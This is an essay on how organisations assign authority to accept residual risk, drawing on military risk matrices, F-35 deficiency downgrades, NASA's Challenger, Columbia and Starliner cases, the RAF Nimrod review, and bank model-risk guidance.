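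Hazards A and B get the same rating although A's expected loss is 450 times as large as B's. Cox calls this range compression. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) quotes him as writing that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

Hazard C has a far larger expected loss than hazard B but a lower rating, so it needs a less senior signature. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) uses two fuel-leak hazards to repeat a ranking reversal that Cox and colleagues had found in revision 882C.

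Severity categories also group very different harms together. Wolters Kluwer criticises an example table from the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN aviation agency, because it puts an accident with one or two deaths in the same category as the total loss of an aircraft and mass casualties. MIL-STD-882E's Catastrophic category likewise begins at a single death.

A chart can give the lower rating to the risk with the larger expected loss because of the shape of its cells. With loss on one axis and probability on the other, points with the same expected loss lie on a falling curve, since a larger loss must go with a smaller probability. The borders between cells are horizontal and vertical, so they cannot follow the curve. Where two ratings share a border, the curve through any point on it crosses from one cell into the other. Some points in the lower-rated cell therefore lie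 above the curve, while some in the higher-rated cell lie below it. Smaller cells reduce the size of these errors but cannot remove them.

Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains Cox's minimum condition for a risk matrix, "weak consistency", which requires every risk with the top rating to be larger than every risk with the bottom rating. Cox proved that under this condition, top-rated and bottom-rated cells can never share an edge, and a hazard in the mildest severity category or at the lowest probability level can never have the top rating.

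The matrix in MIL-STD-882E satisfies both rules. Under the appendix's ranges, a High risk has an expected monetary loss of at least $10,000 and a Low risk has one below $1,000, so a High risk always has a larger expected loss than a Low one.

Cox added two more conditions. A small increase in probability and loss should not take a risk straight from the bottom rating to the top, and risks of equal size should get equal ratings as far as a grid allows. Only one three-colour pattern for a three-by-three or four-by-four matrix satisfies all the conditions, and it gives the bottom rating to every hazard in the mildest category or at the lowest probability. The military matrix departs from this pattern by rating 1E and 4A as Medium, which is defensible because rating either cell Low would break Cox's minimum condition. Cox's axes have an upper end, but a Catastrophic loss has no upper limit, and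 hazard C shows that frequent Negligible losses can add up to a larger loss than some High risks.

When choosing a signatory, however, the boundary between Medium and Serious matters more than the separation of High from Low. Cox's minimum condition does not prevent rating errors at that boundary.

He also showed that a matrix can do worse than a random ranking when probability and severity are negatively correlated, that is, when frequent mishaps tend to be mild and severe ones rare. *Eight to Late* calls this pattern quite common. One would expect it in a well-designed weapon, because engineers work hardest to make the deadliest failures rare.

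Practitioners have objected to how Cox sets up the problem. Glen Alleman, commenting on the *Eight to Late* post, argued that probability and impact are both distributions, so multiplying two single numbers is a mistake. On the crewed spaceflight programme he described, engineers define five levels each for probability and impact in specific engineering terms, and a risk board gathers data on every active risk. The blog's author accepted the point about distributions but replied that Cox's results apply to analyses that define risk by a formula.

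The risk practitioner Julian Talbot (2018) concedes that risk matrices can produce misleading ratings when their users are inexperienced, biased or pursuing an agenda. In another article, he agrees with most of the critics' points but doubts that they apply in practice. He compares studying a matrix apart from its inputs to measuring a drug's lethal dose in a laboratory, which doesn't reflect how people use the drug.

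These replies are persuasive when a board uses the matrix to organise a discussion. They are weaker when a rule ties the signatory to the rating, because the board's discussion can then change who signs only by changing the code. A better reply is that the size of a possible loss can matter as well as the expected loss. An official may reasonably want to hear about a possible $10 million loss even if it is very unlikely, and on that view the order of B and C is not a mistake.

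Supporters also value matrices because they are simple, transparent and need little data. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* considers this argument and still advises against relying on matrices, partly because a qualitative rating can hide differences of several orders of magnitude. A programme that has numbers could give them to the official alongside the rating and send hazards near a boundary to the higher tier. This would deal with the worst cases of compression, but only if the numbers are reliable.

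### One guessed number

The armoured vehicle's ramp shows how little it takes to move a hazard to another tier. With both the valve and the latch fitted, the estimate was 1 in 2 million per vehicle. It assumed that somebody would be under the ramp in 1 burst out of 20. Engineers can test valves on a rig, but this number depends on what soldiers do around a parked vehicle, and suppose that nobody has watched them. If crews like to shelter from the rain there, the true figure might be 1 in 10, which doubles the probability of a death:

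0.0000005 × 2 = 0.000001, or 1 in a million per vehicle

Doubling one guess brings the probability to one in a million or more, so the code changes from 1E to 1D and the program executive officer has to sign.

Testing the complete vehicle couldn't show that the probability of a death is below one in a million. Doing so with 95% confidence would take about three million vehicle lifetimes without a death, and the Army is buying 1,000 vehicles. An estimate this low has to come from multiplying estimates of several larger probabilities, and an error in any of them carries through to the result.

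The verbal descriptions that engineers use when they have no data leave even more room for judgment. For an individual item, Remote means "unlikely, but possible to occur in the life of an item", while Improbable means so unlikely that one can assume it may not happen. A program manager could defend either description for the ramp. Eight to Late summarises research by Budescu, Broomell and Po, which found that people may understand such phrases very differently even when they have guidelines on what the words mean. The same post cites an analysis by Hubbard in which 75% of all responses on a five-point scale were a 3 or a 4. If most risks get one of two neighbouring scores, their ranking depends mostly on which of the two they get.

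Official guidance differs on how much judgement to allow. The *RIO Management Guide* says data and analysis should support each rating. The Department of the Navy's *Risk Management Guide* (2026), written for day-to-day operations, describes risk assessment as a qualitative process that includes the commander's judgement, with numbers "when relevant". A commander who must decide within minutes has little alternative to judgement, but a programme that will spend years designing a vehicle can usually find out how often people stand under its ramp.

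Assigning the higher tier when evidence is missing would encourage a programme to find out. The military standard does this for incomplete software work, and an appendix adds that insufficient evidence about software "should be assessed as risk". A programme could apply the same principle to hardware by asking engineers for a range instead of a single figure. Suppose they can say only that the chance of somebody being under the ramp is between 1 in 50 and 1 in 5. The probability of a death then lies between 1 in 5 million and 1 in 500,000. Because that range includes one in a million, the program executive officer would decide.

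As with the software rule, the program manager would have a reason to pay for the missing work, in this case a study that narrows the range. But the people who guess the number would also guess the range, and they could make it conveniently narrow. Honest ranges for rare events are often wide, so the rule could send many hazards to a more senior official. She would have the same poor evidence, but she could more easily order a study, pay for another safeguard or refuse the risk.

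Experience in service may eventually correct a bad estimate, but for the ramp, the first mishap report could be of a death. If mishap reports show that a risk is higher than the programme believed, the authority for the new level must accept the revised risk.

### Pressure to rate low

A project that wants to keep a decision away from senior officials could also lower the rating on purpose. Downgrades are documented in the F-35 fighter programme, although on a different scale. The military sorts design flaws found in testing, or deficiencies, into two categories. A Category I deficiency may cause death, severe injury or major damage, critically restrict combat readiness or stop the production line. A Category II deficiency could impede or constrain a mission.

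These categories can also affect who decides, although they are not MIL-STD-882E risk levels. According to *F-35 Program Cutting Corners to "Complete" Development*, an investigation by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, the department's rules required a programme to resolve all critical deficiencies before it moved beyond low-rate production, unless the official with milestone decision authority approved a deviation. For the F-35, that official was Ellen Lord, the undersecretary of defense for acquisition and sustainment. Moving a flaw to Category II could therefore remove the need for her approval.

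POGO obtained the minutes of the programme's Deficiency Review Board meeting on 4 June 2018. The board moved 19 deficiencies from Category I to Category II, and 10 of them had no correction plan. One concerned the transponder, which identifies the aircraft to ground controllers. It was supposed to send an emergency signal automatically when the pilot ejects, but it did not. Testers had rated this flaw Category I "High", the highest rating, and the board lowered it to Category II "High" without indicating a plan to fix it.

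In a few of the 19 cases, the board followed the testing engineers' recommendations. For the rest, POGO found no apparent justification in the minutes. According to three entries, the change was made at the direction of the director of engineering, who was not at the meeting. The only person there from the forces that would fly the aircraft in combat was a lieutenant colonel.

The minutes are good evidence that the board lowered the ratings and recorded few reasons. The motive, however, is POGO's allegation that officials were "likely" trying to avoid missing another deadline and exceeding a budget cap. Neither the Department of Defense nor the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, responded to POGO's requests for comment. The board may have had reasons that nobody wrote down, and the passages POGO quotes from the minutes don't mention Lord's approval.

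Later downgrades look more defensible. Marine Corps Times' *Five F-35 issues have been downgraded, but they remain unsolved* (2020) reports that the programme office had downgraded five of 13 Category I deficiencies that journalists had revealed the year before. Two of the five were the same problem in two versions of the aircraft, which became hard to control in steep manoeuvres. The office said new software had improved the handling and gave pilots a clearer indication of the aircraft's angle. A programme ought to lower a rating after a partial fix if the fix works. Outsiders could not check whether this one did, because the office refused to explain the decisions in detail, citing their security classification.

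The programme could also proceed openly with a known flaw. In Navy Times' *Watchdog group to Pentagon* (2018), the programme office explained that it could "resolve" a critical deficiency by fixing it, using a workaround approved by a service's test agency or formally accepting it. Counts of open deficiencies are therefore hard to interpret. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, counted 111 open Category I deficiencies in January 2018 and reported only eight in July 2021. Repairs may explain some of that fall, but formal acceptance or a lower category would also have reduced the number.

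One natural remedy is to have someone outside the project rate the risk, and the F-35 programme already did this in part. Testing engineers recommended the categories, and the test agencies, the services and the programme office then agreed on them, but the board could still lower a category afterwards. According to POGO's sources, 11 of the testers at the June meeting effectively worked for the programme office, so their separate job titles may have given them little independence.

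An outside rater would therefore need control over later changes to a rating as well as the first rating. A workable rule would let a project lower a rating only if the rater agreed in writing. Otherwise, the dispute would go to the authority who can accept risk at the higher level. Under this rule, the board's decision on the F-35's tailhook, which had been damaging the aircraft, could have stood because the test sites agreed with it. The transponder decision would have gone to Lord unless the testers had agreed.

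Outside raters know the system less well than its designers and depend on the project for much of their data. They also have a reason to rate risks too high, since others may blame them for a death but seldom for a delay. If they rate every risk as Serious, program executive officers will have less time to examine the risks that deserve it.

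## Whose agreement is needed besides the signatory's

Even when a rating is accurate, the senior official who signs has to rely on what other people tell her, because she seldom examines the hardware herself. The staff who brief her usually work for the project team that wants to go ahead. NASA and the British armed forces rewrote their rules after losing crews to hazards that somebody in the organisation could have acted on. NASA now requires the agreement of technical specialists outside the programme and of people who speak for the crew. The British forces instead made commanders personally accountable for risks to life.

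### Challenger and the waivers that stayed at lower levels

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and its seven crew members died. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the solid-fuel boosters, past the rubber O-rings that should have sealed it.

In July 1985, after engineers had found damaged O-rings on earlier flights, the booster project manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until a stated problem is resolved. He then waived it for six flights in a row. The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the Challenger accident, reported in 1986 that the senior officials who approved the launch knew about neither the constraint nor the waivers. NASA had no system that ensured such waivers reached every level of management.

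On the night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised against launching in the forecast cold because they feared that stiff O-rings would not seal the joint. Managers at Marshall challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their own engineers. Nobody told the senior NASA officials about the dispute. The commission thought it highly unlikely that those officials would have launched if they had known all the facts.

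In August 1985, however, Marshall and Thiokol had briefed NASA headquarters on the O-ring damage and concluded that the shuttle could keep flying. The commission judged the briefing detailed enough to require a repair before the next flight. Silence was only part of the problem, because officials who hear about a hazard in a briefing that recommends continuing may not realise that they are accepting a risk.

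Authority tiers alone would not have solved this, because a rule about who may accept risks has no effect if the organisation classifies the decision as something else. The booster manager was accepting a risk to seven people each time, but formally he was only waiving a constraint he had imposed himself.

### Columbia and the call for an independent authority

The shuttle Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing seven people. During the launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and broken a hole in the left wing. Foam had come off on many earlier flights, although the design requirements did not allow it. Because those flights had returned safely, managers gradually came to treat the foam as a maintenance problem.

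While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but mission managers did not pursue the request. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board observed in its August 2003 report that the engineers had been left to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have asked for proof that it was safe.

The board also found that the shuttle programme, which was responsible for its own costs and schedule, could waive its own safety requirements. The programme held more than 3,000 waivers for components whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew, and it had left more than a third of them unreviewed for ten years. NASA had strengthened its safety organisation after Challenger, but many safety staff still depended on the programmes for their funding.

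The board therefore recommended an independent technical authority, funded by headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule. The authority would own the technical requirements, have the sole right to waive them, and decide which events counted as anomalies. NASA (2013) traces both its technical authority and its protection of dissenting opinions to the board's findings.

NASA's early rules made technical authorities independent of the programme. According to NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, only people with a formal delegation that traced back to the Administrator, the head of the agency, had technical authority, and their funding came from outside the programme. Under NASA's *Waiver Process*, whoever had agreed to a requirement also had to agree to waive it, unless NASA had formally delegated that decision. The next level of management had to be told about any waiver that could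 affect that level. According to NASA's *Waiver FAQs*, the programme had to follow a technical authority's directions about the authority's own requirements, but it could ask for a review at a higher level.

This is less than the board had asked for. The programme still decides whether to accept a risk, while the technical authority agrees or objects. A reasonable argument for this arrangement is that the agency might rarely fly if only a specialist who answers for safety, but not for the mission, could accept risks. But the person responsible for the schedule still makes the first decision, and the specialist has to be willing to object.

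### Who agrees to what under NASA's present rules

NASA's current rules, the *Agency Risk Management Procedural Requirements* (2022), assign each acceptance to one person with the authority to make it, and explicitly not to a committee. For a space mission, this is usually the programme or project manager, who can delegate some of the work but stays accountable for the decision. The rules took effect in April 2022 and expire in April 2027.

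Each NASA unit agrees risk thresholds with the level above it and refers any risk that exceeds them to that level, whereas the US military uses a fixed matrix that matches each risk level to a rank. In an example from NASA's agency-wide directive, a unit building a science module with a 50 kg weight limit might have to raise the matter once the probability of exceeding that limit passes an agreed figure. For human spaceflight, the Administrator sets the overall attitude to risk, and every manager's decisions must be consistent with it. This arrangement lets managers accept more risk on a cheap satellite than on a crewed capsule, but an outsider cannot tell from the directive how senior the signatory for a given risk must be.

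A risk to safety or mission success needs the agreement of the relevant technical authority as well as the manager's signature. NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) lists three branches of technical authority: engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health and medicine. The relevant authority must agree that the technical case is sound, that the manager is entitled to accept this kind of risk, and that the risk is acceptable.

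Someone outside the project must confirm that the manager is entitled to make the decision, which guards against a rating that sends it to the wrong person. Agreeing that the risk is acceptable is a broader task. NASA explains that the authority must consider whether the decision strikes the right balance between safety, mission success, cost and schedule. This brings cost and schedule back into the judgement of a specialist who was made independent to keep them out. The benefit is that she cannot just certify the calculations and leave the manager to judge whether the risk is acceptable.

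If a risk endangers people, those who speak for them must also consent. NASA requires the official spokesperson for these "risk takers", such as astronauts and pilots, and the risk takers' own managers to agree formally that they will take the risk. An astronaut's spokesperson has a strong reason to ask questions and can refuse more easily than a crew member who does not want to lose her seat.

The arrangement is much weaker for everybody else. The Administrator consents on behalf of the general public, such as people who live under a rocket's flight path. She also heads the agency that wants to launch, so the public depends on her to keep the two roles apart.

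#### Waivers and other hidden acceptances

The directive also closes the gap that the booster manager used in 1985. It treats any decision that affects safety or mission success as a risk acceptance, whatever the project calls it. This includes granting a waiver, relaxing a requirement, cancelling a promised test or moving to the next stage of a project. Each of these decisions needs the manager's signature, the technical authority's concurrence and, if a crew is involved, the crew's consent.

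Even when everybody agrees, the manager must report each acceptance to the level above. Under this rule, the officials above the booster manager would have received six reports about the O-rings before Challenger's last flight. The reports also help the higher level see when small risks accepted by several projects add up to a large one. Managers must track the combined effect of the risks they have accepted, and some decisions about a crewed vehicle require an estimate of the total probability of losing the crew.

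The manager of a small, cheap mission whose failure would be tolerable, such as a miniature satellite, may wait until major milestones to formally accept risks, except risks to her staff or the public.

#### How a disagreement moves up

Suppose a project manager wants to fly a capsule with two valves, either of which can do the job. In testing, a valve stuck 2 times out of 40. She estimates the probability of both sticking at 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 1 in 400, and is willing to accept that. The engineering authority refuses to concur because nobody knows why the valves stuck. If the cause is cold fuel, it will affect both valves at once, and the probability of both sticking could be close to 1 in 20.

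The manager can no longer accept the risk herself. The engineering authority must refer the decision one level up, and if the people there cannot agree, it goes up another level. A more senior manager may be able to pay for new tests or move the launch date.

People without technical authority can object too. NASA has a formal dissent process for anyone who believes a decision is against the agency's interests and important enough for higher management to review. A dissent can go up to the Administrator. The technical authorities are responsible for guiding dissents through the process, and NASA's presentation on the process says people should be able to use it without retribution.

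A refusal to concur therefore stops the manager from going ahead on her own signature, but a more senior official can still decide to fly. The programme and technical chains of command meet only at the Administrator. If the Administrator is determined to launch, nobody inside NASA is independent enough to stop her.

### What these rules missed on Starliner

The 2022 directive was already in force when two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, flew to the International Space Station in Boeing's new Starliner capsule on 5 June 2024. The Space Review's *We failed them* describes how five thrusters failed as the capsule approached the station. Starliner could not move forward and had only limited control over its direction until four of the five recovered. The crew docked, but NASA later brought the capsule home empty, and the astronauts' planned visit of one or two weeks became a stay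 of about nine months.

On 19 February 2026, NASA released the report of an independent investigation and classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. Challenger and Columbia are in the same category, but its threshold is fairly low. According to The Space Review, it covers any accident that causes more than $2 million in damage and any unexpected loss of controlled flight.

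The trouble with Starliner's crewed flight began when NASA accepted the risk posed by its thrusters. Thrusters had failed on both earlier uncrewed flights, and tests before the first of those flights had shown that they might get hotter than their design had been proven to withstand. The investigators concluded that NASA accepted the risk without fixing the heat problem, "effectively mischaracterizing the severity and operational impact" of the risk.

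The manager, the technical authority and the crew's spokesperson all depend on the same technical case, so a mistake in it can get past all three. If the case understates the danger, the manager signs for a smaller risk than the real one, and the spokesperson consents to that smaller risk on the crew's behalf. The technical authority is supposed to catch the error, but can do so only if he has enough data to form his own view.

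For Starliner, NASA often lacked that data. It had bought the flights as a commercial service, and investigators named its early "hands-off approach" as one of three root causes. The others were poor engineering integration at Boeing and a culture at NASA that tolerated more risk in order to have two companies able to carry crews. Military Aerospace's *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* reports a similar view from NASA's outside safety advisers, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, that fixed-price contracts for vehicles still in development had blurred the roles of NASA and its suppliers and affected how they accepted risk.

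Under the directive, the risks a supplier has accepted become NASA's to manage when NASA takes delivery of the system. Jared Isaacman, who became Administrator after the flight, said "We accepted the vehicle" and placed a considerable share of the responsibility on NASA. But NASA can do little to manage a risk if it has not paid for the right to examine it.

#### Who could decide how the crew came home

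After Starliner docked, NASA had to decide whether Wilmore and Williams should return in it, but people at NASA and Boeing were unsure who would make that decision. Gizmodo's *Safety Panel Calls NASA Out for Downplaying the Boeing Starliner Mess* quotes Charlie Precourt, a former shuttle commander on the safety panel, saying that "risk ownership and the decision-making authority were unclear" for too long.

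The panel blamed this on NASA's failure to declare a mishap or a "high-visibility close call" during the flight. Precourt said at a public meeting that a declaration would have made it much clearer who had the authority to decide. According to SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*, the panel called the omission "a diffusion of safety accountability" and recommended that NASA require such declarations for any event that affects crew or spacecraft safety. NASA's summary of the panel's report lists technical authority among the factors behind the agency's biggest challenges.

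Any rule that depends on somebody declaring an emergency has this weakness. A programme that is trying to prove its spacecraft works has a strong incentive to call a failure an anomaly and carry on. The Columbia board had wanted an independent body, rather than the programme, to decide what counted as an anomaly.

The formal route for dissent did not guarantee a fair hearing either. Some of the 66 people the investigators interviewed described advocates for Starliner who seemed to be lobbying instead of presenting the data objectively. One said arguing the opposite case felt like "pushing a rock uphill". Some thought NASA was having to prove the spacecraft unsafe, the same burden Columbia's engineers had faced 21 years before. The team managing the mission published no agendas, so people went to every meeting in case it was the one that settled how the crew would return.

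Interviews are good evidence of how people felt, but they cannot establish that the process silenced a particular warning. The cautious side also won the most important argument, since NASA brought the capsule back empty. On the way down, another thruster failed, leaving only one that could move the capsule in that direction. The investigators found that if that one had failed too, a crew on board would have died. So a badly run process reached the right decision, though perhaps more slowly and with more harm to the people involved than a well-run one.

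Isaacman also faulted senior leaders, up to and including the Administrator at the time, for not getting involved. Raising a decision within NASA's system depends on the people at the top paying attention. They were also under schedule pressure. Starliner was within six months of a planned launch for 41 of the 60 months before the flight. Isaacman said more than 30 launch attempts had caused "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue", as quoted in Central Florida Public Media's *NASA chief blames Boeing, agency for failed Starliner astronaut mission* (2026).

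NASA has since said that it will not fly another crew on Starliner until it understands and corrects the technical causes, so accepting the thruster risk again is not an option for now. Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* reported in June 2026 that even the next flight, without a crew, could be up to a year away.

### Nimrod and the safety case that nobody owned

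The British forces learned a different lesson from the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force aircraft that already had an independent check. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in mid-air and exploded before it could land, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot pipe in a part of the aircraft where the crew could not fight a fire. The aircraft had flown with both the pipe and the refuelling equipment for years.

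The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, to find out why nobody had dealt with the hazard. His *Nimrod Review*, published in October 2009, was especially critical of the aircraft's safety case. BAE Systems had prepared the safety case between 2001 and 2005 for the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team, with QinetiQ as the independent adviser. The exercise should have revealed the danger, but most of the people involved assumed that an aircraft with more than 30 years of service must be safe, and they treated the work as a formality.

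BAE left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", and the project team did not realise how much work was unfinished. QinetiQ gave its approval without checking the analysis properly. The Nimrod's paperwork looked much like what NASA's rules would later require, with a technical case, a manager's reliance on it and an outside expert's agreement, but no one felt personally responsible for whether the aircraft might catch fire.

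Haddon-Cave traced part of this to years of cuts and reorganisation, which had spread responsibility for airworthiness across many people and committees. The ministry's definition of risk acceptance at the time had a similar flaw. The fourth issue of its safety standard, Def Stan 00-56, as quoted in a procedure published by the UK government, described acceptance as a process by which "relevant stakeholders agree that risk may be accepted". If several stakeholders agree and a crew then dies, it is hard to say which of them made the decision.

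### How British duty holders accept risks to life

Haddon-Cave recommended an independent regulator for military flying and a clear line of people who would answer for its safety. In April 2010 the ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority, whose regulations created the duty-holder system. A duty holder is a commander who is personally accountable for the risk to life from the flying under her command. Others, including the engineers who manage the aircraft's design, advise and support her but don't take over that accountability.

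The system has three levels of duty holder. The delivery duty holder is usually the commander of an air station or a similar unit, who sees the flying every day. The operating duty holder, one level up, is typically a two-star officer in charge of a large group of units. The senior duty holder heads the service, as the Chief of the Air Staff does in the RAF, and can take a risk to the Secretary of State for Defence if unable to deal with it.

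At each level, the duty holder must ask whether the risk to life is both tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a phrase from British safety law. A risk is ALARP when the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If the risk fails either test and the duty holder cannot fix that with her own authority and resources, she must refer it to the level above. She can restrict or stop the flying in the meantime.

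The two parts of the test can give different answers. The Health and Safety Executive, which regulates civilian workplaces, suggests 1 in 1,000 per year as the highest risk of death that most workers should face. Suppose a fault in a helicopter's gearbox would cause a fatal crash with a probability of 5 in a million per flight hour, and each crew member flies for 300 hours a year. Each person's risk of dying because of the gearbox is:

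0.000005 × 300 = 0.0015, or 1.5 in 1,000 per year

That is above the ceiling. The station commander orders her engineers to inspect the gearboxes twice as often, and they estimate that this halves the risk to 0.75 in 1,000. That is below the ceiling, provided the job's other hazards don't bring the total back above it.

The commander still has to ask whether she could reasonably do more. If 120 people fly in these helicopters, the expected number of deaths is:

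0.00075 × 120 = 0.09 per year, or 0.9 over the fleet's last ten years

Fitting new gearboxes to the whole fleet would remove the fault and cost £3 million. If the ministry values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is worth about £1.8 million. The cost exceeds the benefit, but not grossly, so the risk is not yet ALARP.

The station commander has no budget for new gearboxes, so the risk goes to the operating duty holder. She can pay for them, limit the flying or pass the risk to the senior duty holder. Under the US military's rules, this decision would go to someone more senior because of the risk's rating alone. In Britain, more serious risks also tend to reach more senior people, but it also matters whether the commander has the means to fix the problem. A modest risk can therefore reach the most senior people if only they can afford the repair.

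This makes it harder to accept a risk simply because one lacks the means to reduce it. A commander who says she accepted the old gearbox because she could not afford a new one has admitted that she should have passed the decision on. But the test depends heavily on estimates. If her engineers had put the probability of a crash at a tenth of what they did, the new gearbox would have looked far too expensive for the reduction in risk, and she could have made the decision herself.

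### What each arrangement secures and what it costs

| | NASA | British military aviation |
|---|---|---|
| Who accepts the risk | One manager in the programme or project | One duty holder in the chain of command |
| Who else must agree | The technical authority | Nobody routinely, although engineers and other specialists advise |
| Consent of the people at risk | Their spokesperson and managers, on their behalf | No separate consent |
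| When the decision goes up | The risk exceeds an agreed threshold, or someone formally objects | The duty holder cannot make the risk tolerable and ALARP |
| Who is at the top | The Administrator | The senior duty holder, and then the Secretary of State |

NASA's arrangement is better than the British military's at bringing out disagreement. A technical authority whose salary comes from outside the programme can withhold agreement without his boss's permission. Banks look for something similar when they have independent staff challenge a model before anyone uses it. A British duty holder also gets advice from specialists, but she can overrule them. The Military Aviation Authority is independent of her and can inspect her work, but it doesn't countersign each risk she accepts.

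A duty holder is not neutral, because she has to deliver the flying as well as keep it safe. Her position is more like that of NASA's programme manager than its technical authority. Personal accountability should make her look for bad news, but her staff may keep it from her if they think she will react badly. Accountability would also have done little to protect the Nimrod crew if a duty holder had received the same safety case and believed it.

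The British arrangement, however, makes it much clearer who made the decision. NASA also assigns each acceptance to one manager, but the technical authorities sign alongside the manager. Each signatory may then assume that another has checked the difficult part, as seems to have happened with the Nimrod's safety case. NASA reduces this danger by asking the technical authority to sign for specific points, including the soundness of the engineering, so he cannot easily say that it was somebody else's concern.

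Both arrangements can cause delay. At NASA, a single objection can send a decision through several layers of management, so an engineer who objects too readily can hold up a launch for a trivial reason. The agency partly controls this by having each level try to settle the objection before passing it up. In Britain, a commander who will personally answer for a death may prefer to stop flying when the evidence is merely incomplete. The RAF grounded its air cadets' gliders in April 2014 over concerns about their airworthiness, and it took years to bring back even part of the fleet. Grounding the gliders removed the risk of a fatal gliding accident, but thousands of teenagers missed the chance to fly.

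A longer approval process is easier to justify when the possible harm cannot be undone and a delay does little damage. NASA had time to debate Starliner's return because the capsule was docked and the crew could stay on the station. It would have had much less time if the station had been losing air. For urgent cases, an organisation needs to decide beforehand who can act alone and how soon the others must review that person's decision.

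The two differ most clearly on consent. NASA asks somebody to speak for the astronauts, much as the US military relies on its user representative. The British duty holder instead decides for people under her orders. Her position can be defended, because a soldier in a war cannot have the right to refuse every dangerous flight, and consent that nobody could withhold would be meaningless. But she could still ask for the crews' views through someone outside her chain of command.

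People outside the organisation have even less of a say. A family living near an airfield has not volunteered for the risk, and no one represents them at the meeting. The Health and Safety Executive allows for this by limiting the public's risk of death to 1 in 10,000 per year, a tenth of the limit for workers. This protects the family better than an official's promise to consider them, because the limit applies whoever signs. NASA's Administrator can consent on the public's behalf, but the people exposed to the risk have no formal way to tell her that they would have refused.

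## How banks approve models with known weaknesses

NASA lets a specialist outside the programme withhold agreement, and large banks keep whole departments for a similar purpose because they accept residual risk from their own models. A bank model turns data into an estimate the bank acts on, such as the chance that a borrower will default or how much a portfolio could lose tomorrow. Every model simplifies, so the bank knows before using it that it will be wrong somewhere. The bank can still approve the model, usually with conditions that reflect the weaknesses its own staff have found.

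For 15 years, the main American text on the subject was *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. SR 11-7 was more explicit than its replacement about who could stop a model, and many banks built their procedures around it.

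### Why a model's errors are a risk

Suppose a bank plans to lend $20,000 each to 10,000 people and expects to lose half of any loan that defaults. Its model predicts that 2% will default, which means 200 defaults and a loss of $2 million. The bank sets its interest rate to earn $2.5 million after other costs, leaving a profit of $500,000. If 3% default instead, loan losses rise to $3 million and the bank loses $500,000 overall. The bank may not discover this error of one percentage point for a year or two.

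A sound model can do similar damage when it is used for the wrong purpose. If the bank uses the same model to price mortgages, the results may be useless even if the calculations are correct. The Federal Reserve therefore treats misuse as a separate source of model risk, and advises extra analysis when a bank extends a model beyond its original application.

The guidance mostly lists harms to the bank itself: financial loss, errors in its accounts and poor decisions. It barely covers harm to borrowers whom the model wrongly rejects, although other laws protect them.

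### From inventory to approval

The bank begins with an inventory of the models it is using or developing. Under SR 26-2, the inventory should hold enough information for the bank to understand its model risk for each model and in total. The total matters because several models may rely on the same data or assumption. If five models all assume that house prices will not fall by more than 10%, a fall of 20% makes all five unreliable at once. SR 26-2 doesn't say how to calculate the total risk. MIL-STD-882E's rules for rating and accepting hazards contain no instruction to consider it.

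Next, the bank decides how material each model is. Materiality combines the model's exposure, such as the size of the portfolio it affects, with its purpose. A model that helps the bank meet a regulatory requirement generally counts as riskier than one that does not. The bank then considers the model's inherent risk, which rises with its complexity, the number of its assumptions and the weakness of its data. Materiality and inherent risk roughly correspond to severity and probability in the military matrix, but the guidance has no grid that combines them. In practice, many banks sort their models into tiers. For a model it judges immaterial, a bank may do little more than list it, monitor its performance and check whether it has become material.

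The loan model is material, so someone other than its developers validates it. Validators examine whether the design makes sense, compare the model's predictions with what happened, and look at how the bank will monitor it. Suppose they try the loan model on past borrowers whom the developers did not use to build it. It does well overall, but among 600 self-employed borrowers it predicts 12 defaults and there were 30. If defaults are independent of one another, the usual random variation (the standard deviation) around 12 is:

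√(600 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 3.4

The result is more than five standard deviations too high, so bad luck is a poor explanation. The validators record a finding that the model predicts a default rate of 2% for the self-employed, when the true rate is probably nearer 5%.

If 1,500 of the 10,000 new borrowers are self-employed, the bank should expect 75 defaults among them instead of 30. The extra 45 defaults would cost $450,000 and wipe out nearly all of the expected profit.

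The bank could reject the model or send it back, but the model works for the other 8,500 borrowers. A conditional approval might allow the bank to use it for employees immediately, cap lending to the self-employed at 300 loans and give the developers six months to find better data. With the cap, the known error should cause about nine extra defaults, a loss of about $90,000. Whoever approves the model accepts that loss and any that result from errors the validators missed.

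In 2011, the Federal Reserve and OCC told banks that if validators found significant deficiencies in a model, the bank should bar it or permit it only under very tight constraints until the deficiencies were fixed. If they were too severe to fix within the model's framework, the bank was to reject the model. Under the milder 2026 text, validation "clarifies appropriate use and whether corrective actions may be warranted", and the bank decides what to do.

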